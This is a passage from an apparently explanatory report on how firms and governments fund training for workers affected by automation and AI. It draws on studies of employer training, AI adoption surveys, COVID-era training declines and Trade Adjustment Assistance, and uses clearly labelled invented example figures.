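The figures are invented, and real skills fade less predictably. But the example shows why advice that suits a school leaver can be wrong for a displaced worker of 55. An older worker may also have learned many of the lasting skills already. A claims clerk with 20 years' experience can probably negotiate and read a contract better than most graduates, but she lacks a qualification or knowledge of the particular tools used in a new job.

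Young people may already be reacting to the risk of automation. Conzelmann and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which school students moved from vocational to academic courses as routine work declined in related occupations. This finding does not show whether switching benefited the students.

Courses can combine both kinds of skill. The German updates added digital terms and social ones, such as teamwork and negotiation, mostly in occupations highly exposed to technology. Salomons and colleagues think apprentices may have gained more because unions and BIBB insisted on skills that other employers could also use. German law requires training to prepare people for a changing world of work, and BIBB adds in its guide that apprentices should learn how to keep learning.

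A college could keep a core of slow-changing subjects for many years and teach particular software in short units that teachers can replace without seeking approval for a whole new programme. A displaced clerk who already knew much of the core could take only the units she needed. To keep those units up to date, the college would still have to pay teachers for time to revise them or hire people who have recently used the tools at work.

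## When firms train their own workers

Firms can often teach new software sooner than colleges can, and they reach many people. The share of workers who take part in continuing vocational training courses ranges from 30% to 70% across EU countries, according to the OECD study *Training in Enterprises*. But this share doesn't reliably show how much they learn, because countries where many workers attend courses don't necessarily have many hours of training per worker.

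What a firm is willing to teach depends on who will benefit from the skill: the firm, the worker or a competitor.

### Who benefits from general skills

Suppose a course in negotiation makes a claims clerk worth $3,000 a year more to any insurer. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that in a competitive market, other insurers would then offer her $3,000 more. Her employer would have to match the offer or lose her, so it would gain nothing from the course. Becker concluded that trainees, not firms, would bear the cost of general training (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026, *Managing the Human Fallback*). The clerk would pay by accepting a lower wage while she learned.

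Firms have a reason to pay part of the cost of teaching firm-specific skills. Knowing how her insurer's own filing system works doesn't help a clerk get a better offer elsewhere, so the insurer can keep part of the gain from training her.

Yet firms do pay for general skills. In 1999, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained that they do so because training often raises productivity by more than it raises pay. If the course makes the clerk worth $3,000 more a year but her pay rises by only $1,000, she gets a third of the benefit, and the insurer gains $2,000 for every year she stays. This can happen because other employers can't tell how much she has learned, because changing jobs is hard or expensive for her, or because a union agreement keeps pay differences small.

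### A simple rule for when to train

The firm's gain doesn't last for ever. The clerk may leave, and what she learned may go out of date. A simple rule is that training pays if

$$\frac{G}{r+q+d} > C$$

where $G$ is the firm's yearly gain, $r$ is the interest rate, $q$ is the share of workers who quit each year, $d$ is the share of the skill's value that disappears each year, and $C$ is the cost of the training, including the working time it takes up. With a gain of $2,000 a year, the left side comes to:

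| | Interest | Quits | Loss of value | Most the firm should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill stays useful | 5% | 15% | 0% | $10,000 |
| The skill loses 10% of its value a year | 5% | 15% | 10% | $6,700 |

An $8,000 course is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. A 10% loss is realistic, since employers' answers to the World Economic Forum imply that about 9.4% of core skills change each year.

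Faster change therefore increases the need for training while reducing what each course is worth to the firm. The yearly gain from a course may also rise, for example if a clerk could not do the redesigned job without it. With a 10% loss of value, the gain would have to rise to $3,000 a year before the firm would again pay $10,000.

The firm can also choose cheaper training, such as a lesson on a new tool that might cost $500. If the lesson initially brings in $2,000 a year and that gain halves every year, it is still worth about $2,900. Rapid change therefore favours short lessons on current tools over long courses, which may be why so much of the training workers get in AI is brief.

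In Germany, workers seem to gain less from training when it comes with new technology. *Technological Change and Returns to Training* (2023) followed workers over time, including whether they had started to use new technology at work. In general, people who trained had higher wages and more stable jobs. But those who got both training and new technology were no better off than those who got neither. The training may only have helped them keep up, or their employers may have kept the gains, and wages alone can't show which.

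### Hiring, outsourcing or automating instead

A firm that lacks a skill can train its workers, hire someone who has it, or pay another company to do the work. The OECD notes that costs and benefits seem to drive the choice, but that there is little evidence on why firms prefer one option to another. With automation, a firm can also buy software that makes the skill unnecessary.

Suppose the insurer needs someone to check its software's decisions. Training a clerk would cost $6,000, while recruiting someone who can already do the job would cost $4,000 plus $5,000 in severance pay for the clerk, so training is cheaper. But if a clerk has just resigned, the insurer owes no severance and hiring is cheaper. An insurer with only a few disputed claims a month might do better to send them to a specialist firm. If a new version of the software is likely to check its own decisions in two years, training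 would bring in at most $4,000, less than its cost, and the insurer may prefer to wait.

Firms that adopt AI can also hire fewer people. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), economists at Denmark's central bank compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that didn't, measuring each against its own earlier employment trend. By late 2025, employment relative to trend was 11% lower at the adopters than at the other firms. The gap came entirely from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired less, especially in occupations exposed to AI, but didn't cut existing staff. A firm that shrinks this way needs its remaining staff to take on the changed work, which gives it a reason to train them.

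### Whether automation leads to more training

The best European evidence suggests that, on balance, firms spend less on training after they automate. New technology could make training more valuable because somebody has to learn to use it, but it could also reduce the value of training if it does the tasks workers used to learn.

*Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Brunello, Rückert and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in training at firms that adopted advanced digital technologies, such as robots, with changes at firms that didn't, using data from 25 EU countries, Britain and the United States. At first there was hardly any difference. After two years, adopters' investment in training per employee had fallen by 11.3% relative to the other firms, and after three years by 13.8%, which is equivalent to a drop from €400 per employee to about €345.

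In an earlier version of the study, Brunello and colleagues (2023) also estimated how firms' output depends on their use of technology and on the training their employees have built up. They concluded that the two are substitutes, meaning the more technology a firm uses, the less an extra euro of training adds to its output. At least part of the fall in spending could have other causes. Adopters may have hired people who already had the skills, or moved courses online, where the same lesson costs less.

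Swiss data seem to show the opposite. According to *Digital Transformation in Switzerland* (2024), 62% of workplaces that used many digital technologies paid for training linked to technology, compared with 46% of those that used few. The report also cites research finding that workplaces gain more from new technology if they combine it with training. But the Swiss comparison covers only one kind of training and doesn't follow workplaces before and after they adopted a technology.

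Both findings can be true if technology training replaces other courses. Swiss workplaces that paid for technology training spent an average of 20% of their training budget on it. If the firm in the example did the same, it would spend €69 of its €345 per employee on technology training, leaving €276 for other courses. If it had spent nothing on technology training before, other courses would have lost nearly a third of their funding. Workers would learn to use the new tool but get less of the broader training that could help them move to another job.

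### An experiment with German tax firms

Comparisons between firms can't fully separate the effect of technology from other differences between them. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) therefore uses an experiment with 1,736 German tax advisers in independent practices, typically with about nine employees. The advisers estimated what share of the main tasks in four occupations could already be automated. The researchers then showed three randomly chosen groups some or all of the official estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. A control group saw only its own answers.

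The official figure was 100% for tax clerks, who do bookkeeping, payroll and VAT returns, and 62% for tax advisers. Nearly all the advisers had guessed lower. Those who saw all four estimates raised their own by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 points for advisers.

The information made firms more likely to plan training, including in specialised digital skills, legal software and AI. It didn't change their hiring or firing plans, or the number of jobs they advertised. The advisers also expected higher revenue and profits but hardly any increase in wages. Acemoglu and Pischke would expect firms to pay for general skills under that condition.

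Brüll and colleagues measured plans, so this is stronger evidence about employers' intentions than about training itself. An employer who has just learned that software could do a clerk's whole job may find it embarrassing to plan no training. German tax firms have also struggled for years to find clerks, which gives them more reason than most employers to keep the ones they have. Because a fixed fee schedule largely sets their prices, they can profit from automation only by serving more clients or cutting costs. An insurer with plenty of applicants and a fixed number of claims might react differently.

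### What firms that use AI report

Surveys of firms that already use AI show that many of them retrain staff, though usually for the jobs they already have. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about this every August since 2024. The results for service firms are in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, and in Fortune (2025):

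| Service firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Of those, retrained staff because of AI | 24% | 35% | just over a third |
| Laid off staff because of AI | – | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer people because of AI | – | 12% | 15% |

The share of AI-using firms that retrain their workers hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. But because many more firms now use AI, the share of all service firms that retrain workers rose from about 14% to 21%.

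Firms' plans were a poor guide to what they later did. In August 2025, nearly half of the service firms that used AI planned to retrain workers over the next six months, and 13% expected layoffs, according to Fortune. A year later, only about a third had retrained anyone in the previous six months, and 4% had laid anyone off. The comparison is rough because the two periods differ and many of the firms in the 2026 survey had only recently started to use AI. Still, the gap is a reason to give the German tax advisers' plans slightly less weight.

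"Retraining" in this survey mostly means upskilling. Firms taught staff to use chatbots, write better prompts, automate repetitive tasks and check the results for errors. These skills don't prepare a claims clerk for another occupation if her unit closes. Some firms hired consultants or held workshops, while others relied on colleagues to teach each other. The training probably reaches few people, since only 17% of workers use AI at the typical service firm that uses it.

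International surveys also find few AI-related job cuts so far. In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), 39% of employers that used AI had increased their staff over the previous year. Another 11% had cut staff, compared with 12% of other employers. Of the firms that blamed AI for cuts, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both. Among these firms, 47% reported that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff.

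The OECD's summary, *The employment impact of AI*, puts the risk higher for people who work for large employers, whereas in Denmark the fall in employment came from smaller firms. One possible reason for the difference is that a company with thousands of employees is more likely to have made at least one cut because of AI, even if the cut is small relative to its size.

An earlier round of the OECD surveys, in 2022, covered finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023), in *The impact of AI on the workplace*, found that workers fared better where employers provided training and consulted them about AI. The training may not be the cause, since employers who provide it may also treat their workers better in other ways. The OECD also reports that firms in that round named a lack of skills as the second biggest barrier to adopting AI, after cost. A firm that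 trains its staff early may therefore be able to use AI sooner, so technology and training may not always be substitutes.

### How beginners lose the chance to learn

Much of what people learn at work doesn't come from courses. A new claims clerk types up files for an experienced adjuster, hears how the adjuster deals with an angry caller and gradually learns to recognise a suspicious claim. If software does the typing, the insurer may no longer need the clerk, who then loses the chance to learn from the adjuster.

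*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that automation can reduce this kind of learning even if every beginner still finds a job. In the model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each expert in business employs several novices to do routine work, and each novice eventually becomes as skilled as their employer.

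Suppose eight novices work for two claims adjusters, four for each. On an invented scale, the adjusters' skills are 10 and 6, so the novices end up with an average skill of 8. Software then takes over half of the routine work, and each adjuster needs only two novices. The other four find work with two weaker adjusters, who couldn't previously afford to hire anyone:

| Adjuster's skill | Novices before | Novices after |
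|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average skill the novices reach** | **8** | **5.75** |

All eight still have jobs and four adjusters now handle claims instead of two, so output rises immediately. But the next generation of adjusters is less skilled, and so are the novices who later learn from them. In the full model, output keeps growing, but it can grow more slowly than it would have without the automation.

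The novices would accept lower pay to work for the best adjuster, much as trainees in Becker's model pay for their own training. But wages can't fall below zero, and banks won't lend against know-how, which they can't seize if the borrower defaults. Novices can offer routine work in exchange for the chance to learn, but automation makes that work less valuable.

The result changes if software also saves the experts time. If each adjuster could supervise twice as many claims, the best two would again need four novices each, and the average skill would return to 8. Technology that creates new work for novices would help too. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI, though thin, fits the pessimistic case better. Anecdotal reports describe graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but there are no data yet on whom they learn from there.

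AI can also help beginners do better work. Brüll and colleagues cite a study in which customer service agents' productivity rose by 14% with an AI assistant, and the least experienced agents gained most. An OECD working paper, *Opportunities and drawbacks of using artificial intelligence for training*, suggests that AI tools could make training more accessible to people who now receive little of it. But beginners who perform better with an assistant may not have learned to do the job without it.

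### Keeping workers in practice

Experienced workers can lose skills too if they stop using them. Singh and colleagues cite a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. In another study they cite, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new set of coding tools gained little speed and were worse at reading and fixing code on their own.

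A firm can prevent some of this by leaving part of the work to people, but it loses output if the AI is better at the job. Singh and colleagues modeled this choice. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an insurer's AI settles 90% of claims correctly when it works, and a clerk settles 60%. The clerk takes over completely whenever the AI fails. If the insurer gives her a fifth of the claims this year, she will settle 70% correctly next year, but otherwise she will slip to 50%.

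| | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claims lost this year through practice, per 100 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Claims gained next year, per 100 | 2 | 6 |

Practice is worthwhile for a firm only if the AI fails often enough. More reliable AI can therefore discourage a firm from keeping workers in practice, leaving them less prepared on the rare occasions when they have to take over.

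Who gets to practise depends on how easily workers can leave. If workers can't leave, the firm in the model gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, firms may compete for them by offering jobs that build skills, especially where pay scales prevent firms from raising wages. Firms then have a reason to favour stronger workers, for whom an extra skill is worth more in the job market. This qualifies Becker's argument, because the risk of losing staff can sometimes lead a firm to teach general skills, although beginners may not benefit.

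Some employers already limit how staff use AI. According to Singh and colleagues, the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to define a problem themselves before they use AI. Employers can also require staff to handle a minimum number of cases without it. Either rule takes working time, so a firm that expects its beginners to leave soon has less reason to adopt one.

### Who gets the least training

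Firms tend to give more training to managers, to people with permanent contracts, and to young, skilled and well-paid employees, according to research the OECD reviews. The OECD adds that the reasons for these differences remain unclear.

People whose jobs machines could take over also get little training, though they may need it most. Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*, describe this as a paradox that earlier studies have found. Heß, Janssen and Leber (2023), in *The effect of automation technology on workers' training participation*, found such a training gap in Germany.

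The rule for when to train can explain part of this pattern. The chance that the firm will abolish a job reduces the value of training in the same way as the chance that the worker will quit. These invented figures again assume a gain of $2,000 a year, 5% interest and a skill that loses 10% of its value a year:

| Claims clerk | Most the firm should pay |
|---|---|
| Permanent job, 15% chance of quitting each year | $6,700 |
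| The same, but five years from retirement | $5,200 |
| The same, but with a further 20% chance each year that the job ends | $4,000 |
| Temporary job, 50% chance of leaving each year | $3,100 |

A $5,000 course would be worth buying for the first two clerks but not for the others. Workers may make a similar calculation and decline a course for a job they don't expect to keep.

Training for a different job at the same firm would avoid the problem, because the gain would continue after the old job ended. But the firm needs a vacancy to move the clerk into, and the New York survey shows that most firms are training workers for the jobs those workers already hold.

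The $4,000 also includes only the insurer's potential gain. If the clerk's job ends and her skills are out of date, she could lose several times that amount in pay every year. The insurer has no financial reason to consider that loss, which is one argument for training levies and subsidies.

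## What the COVID-19 lockdowns did to firms' training

In spring 2020, governments closed workplaces and banned most in-person meetings. This left many employees with little work and many employers with little revenue. Firms' use of their training budgets during this period is the best recent evidence of how a sudden shock affects employer training.

### Why a crisis can raise or lower training

Much of the cost of training is the working time it takes up. Suppose a course for an insurer's claims clerk costs $2,000 in fees and $4,000 in working time. During a lockdown people drive less and make fewer claims, so the clerk has idle hours and the course costs the insurer only the fee. If nothing else changed, firms would train more in a slump, and those with the least work would train most.

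But a crisis also makes training less valuable to the firm. In normal times, by the simple rule for when to train, a course that brings in $2,000 a year is worth about $6,700 to the insurer. Now suppose the insurer also sees a 20% chance each year that it will have to close her unit, and that the course brings in half as much because there are fewer claims to settle:

| | Cost of the course | Value to the insurer |
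|---|---|---|
| Normal times | $6,000 | $6,700 |
| The clerk has idle hours | $2,000 | $6,700 |
| Her unit may also close | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| The yearly gain also halves | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In the last case the insurer only breaks even, so it won't buy the course if it is short of cash. A ban on meetings also makes classroom courses unavailable at any price, which ordinary recessions don't do.

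We can't tell from theory alone whether firms train more or less in a slump. *Corporate Training and Skill Gaps* (Pouliakas and Wruuck, 2022) cites several studies in which firms trained less as unemployment rose, but also the argument that slumps are a good time to train because firms lose less output when workers spend time training.

### The recession of 2008 to 2009

*Training in the Great Recession* (2020) examines a recession without lockdowns, using German records that link employees' training histories to their employers. The recession appears to have reduced training in 2009 and 2010, so the effect came late and outlasted the recession. Firms may have gone ahead with courses they had already booked, then booked fewer. The effect was stronger for people in unskilled jobs than for those in skilled ones.

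Bellmann, Gerner and Leber (2014) found in *Firm-provided training during the great recession* that German employers cut training in 2009 whether or not the crisis had hit them, although those it had hit were more likely to do so. Idle hours can't have been the main influence, because firms with less work would then have trained more. The cuts at firms the crisis hadn't hit suggest that uncertainty mattered too.

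Bellmann and colleagues also found that training for existing staff varied much more than apprenticeships did. That makes sense because apprentices have contracts for several years, while a firm can cancel next month's course.

### How much training fell in 2020

The clearest yearly figures for Europe come from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, which surveys about 13,500 firms a year. It asks them whether they invested in staff training in the last financial year, and whether a lack of people with the right skills is an obstacle to their investment in general. Pouliakas and Wruuck report these results for the EU:

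| Survey period | Firms that invested in training | Firms that lacked skilled staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 64% | 69% |
| 2018/19 | 67.5% | 79% |
| 2019/20 | 65.6% | 74% |
| 2020/21 | 54% | 79% |

The share of firms investing in training had grown slowly for several years, but then fell by 13.5 percentage points, or one fifth, in two years. Firms that lacked skilled staff were still more likely than other firms to invest in training, but their training fell by about as much.

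The survey includes some of the same firms in different years, so it also shows which ones stopped training. Before the pandemic, about 22% of firms that had been training reported no training the next time they took part. During the pandemic, about 32% did. The share of firms that started training after reporting none fell from 39% to 29%. Young firms were more likely to stop. Small and medium-sized firms and those that struggled to get finance were too, though the evidence for this is less clear. Innovative firms and those that paid high wages were more likely to continue.

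Cedefop's *Continuing vocational training in enterprises in the EU* (2026) compares 2020 with 2015, using a much larger official survey of private firms with at least ten staff. It shows a smaller fall, and a wide gap between small and large firms:

| Staff | Firms offering courses, 2020 | Change since 2015 | Staff who took a course, 2020 | Course hours per 1,000 hours worked, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
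| 10–49 | 50.3% | −5.7 points | 27.5% | 3.5 |
| 50–249 | 72.3% | −3.4 points | 35.0% | 4.2 |
| 250 or more | 88.5% | −3.5 points | 54.5% | 8.4 |
| **All** | **54.9%** | **−5.3 points** | **42.4%** | **6.0** |

The share of all staff who took a course fell only slightly, from 42.9% to 42.4%. It rose slightly in large firms and fell slightly in small ones, widening the gap between them by 4.6 points.

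These figures probably understate how much the lockdowns reduced training. They include anyone who took a course in 2020, even in January or February. The comparison with 2015 also misses any growth in training before the pandemic, and the investment bank's survey suggests there was some.

The figure for course hours can also be misleading, because it is a rate per hour worked and people worked fewer hours in 2020. Suppose a firm's staff worked 100,000 hours in 2015 and 92,000 in 2020. At the EU averages of 6.4 and 6.0 course hours per 1,000 hours worked, they would have spent 640 hours on courses in 2015 and about 550 in 2020, a fall of 14%, although the rate fell by only 6%.

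The share of firms offering courses fell by 33 percentage points in Finland and 19 in Denmark, but rose by 7 in Italy, where the pandemic struck early. Part of Italy's increase could be compulsory health and safety courses, which the survey counts as training. In Spain, fewer firms offered courses and staff spent fewer hours on them, yet the share of staff who took part rose by almost 10 percentage points. Spanish firms seem to have given shorter courses to more of their staff.

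When asked directly about the pandemic, some 42% of Greek firms said they had run less training than planned, and only 9% reported no effect. But 23% had organised some training they would not otherwise have run, so the pandemic also created training needs. These percentages are rough because three quarters of the Greek firms surveyed did not respond.

### German apprenticeships

*The effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on vocational education and training* (Dummert and Umkehrer, 2023) uses an annual employer survey that Germany's employment research institute, the IAB, was already running when the pandemic began. It compares 7,516 workplaces that trained apprentices or had recently done so. After the first lockdown, 44% of these workplaces reported medium to very strong economic harm. Sales in this group fell by an average of 24% between 2019 and 2020, while sales at the rest rose by 1%.

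Dummert and Umkehrer compared how training changed in the two groups. For example, suppose the share of workplaces that signed new apprenticeship contracts fell from 42% to 35% in the harder-hit group and from 42% to 40% in the other. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two changes, a fall of five points. The actual results were:

| | Level in 2019 | Effect in 2020 | Effect in 2021 |
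|---|---|---|---|
| Newly qualified apprentices whom the employer kept on | 74% | −7.2 points | −6.8 points |
| Workplaces that signed new apprenticeship contracts | 42% | −5.3 points | −3.9 points (uncertain) |
| Workplaces that had at least one apprentice | 76% | −2.0 points (uncertain) | −2.7 points (uncertain) |

Few employers gave up apprenticeships altogether, though some small ones in western Germany seem to have done so. Young people who had just qualified or were about to start lost the most. *The Short-Run Effects of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Vocational Education in Germany* (2021), an earlier version of the study, gave larger estimates for 2020, at 9.6 points for apprentices kept on and 6.7 for new contracts.

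This method can't detect cuts that all employers made alike. That could be important, because in 2009 even firms that escaped the crisis reduced their training. Across Germany, new apprenticeship contracts fell by 11% between 2019 and 2020, to 467,500, although part of that decline would probably have happened anyway.

Dummert and Umkehrer repeated the analysis for the 2009 recession and found very similar effects. There were no contact restrictions in 2009, so lost business and uncertainty probably explain most of the cuts in apprenticeships in 2020 as well. Employers' explanations fit this. In December 2020, almost all of those planning to offer fewer apprenticeships cited reasons such as money or doubts about future business, while 36% mentioned difficulty recruiting because of contact restrictions. By September 2021, employers' main complaint was a lack of applicants.

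In August 2020, the German government began offering small and medium-sized employers a bonus for keeping up their apprentice numbers. In December, only 1.8% of employers eligible to train apprentices reported having received the bonus. Only 43% had heard of the scheme, and fewer than half of those knew who qualified.

### Which American programmes survived

The United States has no comparable survey of employers. In spring 2021, 682 employers in apprenticeship networks, many of them in Wisconsin, answered questions about what had happened to their training programmes. The results are only a rough guide, because these employers are not typical of American firms and exclude any that had closed during the pandemic.

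Internships fared worst. The odds that an employer had cancelled or suspended an internship were about two and a half times those for an apprenticeship. Programmes whose certificates counted only within the company were less likely to continue. Programmes that paid their trainees were more likely to continue than unpaid ones, possibly because employers who pay trainees usually expect useful work from them and so lose more by sending them home.

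Employers were also more likely to interrupt training if they expected the pandemic to harm their business in future, but the harm it had already done made no clear difference. This fits the insurer example, since past losses don't change what a course will bring in later, unless the firm has run out of money.

### How far online courses filled the gap

Firms that could teach online may have avoided the fall in training altogether. Müller (2024), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and firms' E-learning use*, combined a survey of German firms with administrative records on their workers. The pandemic reduced the training that firms provided by up to 11 percentage points, but being able to use e-learning fully offset this reduction.

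Part of that result may be due to the kind of firm that can teach online. An insurer whose staff already work on laptops can move a course to video more easily than a restaurant can, and probably lost less business. Müller warns that such differences between firms could make access to training more unequal.

Müller's estimate seems to conflict with Cedefop's figures, in which the share of German firms offering courses rose by 1.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2020. Müller's estimate is more believable, because 81% of the German firms in Cedefop's sample didn't respond, and Cedefop advises extreme caution with the German data.

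In Britain, seven in ten organisations had increased their use of digital learning over the previous year, according to a survey by the personnel managers' association CIPD and the consulting firm Accenture, reported by Personnel Today. Only 36% had spent more on learning technology, so many must have managed with tools they already had. The figures don't show whether staff received as much training as before.

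Some employees taught themselves. LIfBi's *Digitale Weiterbildung erfährt durch Corona einen Schub* summarises a German study of nearly 1,800 adults who had jobs in February 2020. Informal digital learning, such as following an online tutorial, reached groups of employees who had not used it before. But the researchers suspect that much of this may have been people learning to use video calls and team software. Those skills kept work going in 2020 but did little to prepare anyone for a different job.

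Online teaching is also a poor replacement for learning from colleagues. Pouliakas and Wruuck cite research showing that lockdowns and distancing rules reduced informal learning at work even more than they reduced organised training.

Whether online courses teach as well as classroom courses remains unclear. According to the OECD, online courses can reach many more people without much new spending on buildings, but quality is a problem and some adults may find them hard to use. Artmann, Kruppe and Lang (2025) wrote in *The Effects of Online vs. In-Person Instruction in Subsidized Further Training* that little was known about how online and classroom courses compare, even in Germany, where publicly subsidised courses moved online on a large scale.

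### Whether people trained in their idle hours

Under short-time work schemes, employers cut hours instead of dismissing staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Furlough schemes do the same for people who stop work completely. Both should be good opportunities to train. A clerk who loses two days a week for 12 weeks has about 190 free hours, enough for a short vocational course. At the EU average of six course hours per 1,000 hours worked, a full-time employee would take nearly 20 years to get that much training.

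There is little sign that firms used the time freed by short-time work for training on a large scale. More than a million German employees were on short-time work at the peak in 2009, yet training fell that year. In the European Investment Bank's survey, firms that had trained staff were no more likely than similar firms that had not to have put people on leave or cut their hours because of the pandemic. Pouliakas and Wruuck suggest that short-time work schemes may have made room for training, but they offer no direct evidence.

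The survey comparison is inconclusive. Firms that cut hours were often short of money, which could hide a positive effect of the spare time on training. Some may also have relied on free online lessons, which the survey doesn't count because it measures investment.

Practical problems probably kept many idle workers from training. Courses have fixed dates, but an employer may learn on Friday that there is no work on Monday, and may need everyone back two weeks later. Somebody also has to pay the course fee. Most people on short-time work expect to return to the same job, so they have little reason to learn another.

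### Whether crises speed up automation

Installing new technology can be less disruptive during a recession. An insurer that replaces its claims system has to stop work for a while and move staff around, which disrupts less work when there are few claims to handle. If many firms install new technology during a recession, workers need new skills just as their employers are cutting training.

The best evidence that recessions speed up automation comes from the recession of 2008 to 2009. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), by the economists Hershbein and Kahn, compared online job adverts across American cities. Employers raised their skill requirements more in the cities that the recession had hit hardest. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, even though employers should become less choosy as unemployment falls. The increases also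 coincided with more investment in equipment and were largest in routine office occupations. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession accelerated the automation of routine work.

The pandemic pushed firms to use more digital technology. In the European Investment Bank's 2021 survey, 42% of firms that trained staff had taken steps to become more digital in response to the pandemic, compared with 30% of firms that didn't train staff. Much of this was remote work or online selling, which is different from task automation. But going digital can also remove tasks. If an insurer puts its claims form online because the post room is closed, customers enter their own details, and the clerk who used to do this loses that task permanently.

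Like training, digital investment was uneven. Brookings' *Drivers of digital adoption during the pandemic and the widening digital gap* finds that management quality and existing digital skills were key factors in which businesses adopted digital technology. Half of the firms that already trained their staff expected a lasting increase in the use of digital technology, compared with 38% of other firms. So workers at the least digital firms often got neither new tools nor training, which would put them at a disadvantage if they later lost their jobs.

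Skill needs don't seem to have eased while training fell. Between 2019/20 and 2020/21, the share of EU firms that lacked skilled staff rose from 74% to 79%, and the share that invested in training fell by more than 11 percentage points. New technology may not have caused the rise in shortages, because shortages also grow when firms start hiring again after a lockdown.

Firms that automate during a crisis may not make up for the lost training later. In Brunello and colleagues' study, firms that adopted digital technology then cut their training budgets relative to other firms.

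### How far training has recovered

The number of new apprenticeship contracts in Germany rose by 1.2% in 2021 but was still about 10% below its 2019 level. The number of young people looking for an apprenticeship fell again that year, so employers' caution was no longer the only reason for the shortfall.

For the EU as a whole, Cedefop thinks the fall between 2015 and 2020 was most likely a one-off result of the pandemic. The steady growth in the investment bank's figures before 2020 supports that view. But the survey Cedefop uses runs only every five years, so its 2020 round can't show whether training returned to normal.

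Employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys, mostly large companies, reported a clear rise in training between the 2023 and 2025 editions. Training at small firms needed a larger recovery, and it is less certain that this has happened.

### What would differ in a shock from AI

Lockdowns interrupted work without making most of it obsolete. When restaurants reopened, they needed cooks with the same skills as before. By contrast, if software takes over claims handling, an insurer's clerks may have no job to return to. Short-time work would then only postpone their layoffs unless they used the time to train for other work, and their employer has little reason to pay for that training if it has no vacancy for them.

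Firms that use AI successfully should have less trouble paying for training. The German tax advisers in Brüll and colleagues' experiment expected automation to raise their profits and planned more training. But a firm that loses customers to competitors with better software would be in much the same position as the hard-hit firms of 2020.

Uncertainty about automation could harm firms' training more than uncertainty did in the pandemic. Employers in 2020 could expect the lockdowns to end, but an insurer can't know when claims software will stop improving. The insurer may put off an expensive course year after year because the skill could soon be out of date.

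Online teaching, however, should help more. Office workers are among the most exposed to AI, and they are also the easiest for employers to teach online. Many firms that had to improvise online courses in 2020 now know how to run them.

The people most at risk from a recession and from AI are partly the same. During the lockdowns, firms protected apprentices who already had a contract, but took on fewer new ones and kept fewer of those who had just qualified. So far, firms that use AI have also mostly hired fewer beginners and kept their existing staff. If a recession arrived while AI was spreading, young people could lose out for both reasons. Firms would have idle hours in which to train the staff they kept, but they could also cheaply install software that made some of that training unnecessary.

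## Paying for retraining and supporting workers through it

An employer that is closing a unit gains nothing from training that unit's workers, so the workers or the government have to pay. Governments mostly help with course fees, but trainees on longer courses usually lose more in wages than they owe in fees.

### Why people turn down training that would pay

Two years at college would cost the 35-year-old claims clerk in the earlier example $50,000, including $44,000 in lost pay, but would then add about $7,100 a year to her pay until she retires. She may still have good reasons not to enrol.

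A worker who retrains has to pay her rent while she studies. In the United States, unemployment insurance replaces part of her old wage, usually for up to six months, but to receive it she normally has to be available for work unless the state has approved her course. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research institute Equitable Growth, points out that the system was not designed for retraining.

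Borrowing is difficult too, because a bank can't repossess a nursing qualification if she defaults. If a bank did lend her the whole $50,000 at 8% interest over ten years, she would repay about $7,450 a year. That is slightly more than her raise, so she would be no better off until she was 47.

She also can't be sure that the course will lead to the job. *Adjusting to Automation* reports that only 37% of people who trained under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, found work in the occupation they had trained for. If the clerk faced the same odds and gained nothing in any other job, successful trainees would need a raise of over $7,000 a year for the average trainee to break even. That would use up the whole expected gain. This example is too pessimistic, since many trainees gain something even in a different job. But she can't spread the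 risk over many courses, as a government can. This is one reason for governments to pay for training, or to offer loans that people repay only if they earn enough.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the main American precedent for giving extra help to people who lose their jobs for a particular reason. President Kennedy proposed it while seeking to lower tariffs, arguing that workers harmed by foreign competition should not bear the full cost. People now make much the same argument about AI, saying that if the country as a whole gains, it can afford to help those who lose out.

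Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. If they succeeded, they could get up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if they joined a free training course. But workers filed 26 applications in roughly the first six years, and officials approved none, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Congress had written a strict test, and the tariff commission interpreted it even more strictly.

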